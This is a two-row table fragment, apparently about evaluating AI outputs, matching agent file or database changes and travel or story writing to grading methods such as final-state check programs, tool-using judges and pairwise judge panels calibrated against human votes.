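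| Agent's changes to files or a database | Program that checks the final state, plus a judge with tools for the rest | Choose the right checks and rely on their results |
| Travel guide or story | Pairwise judging by a panel, checked against a sample of human votes | Share the readers' taste and resist every bias that the panel has in common |
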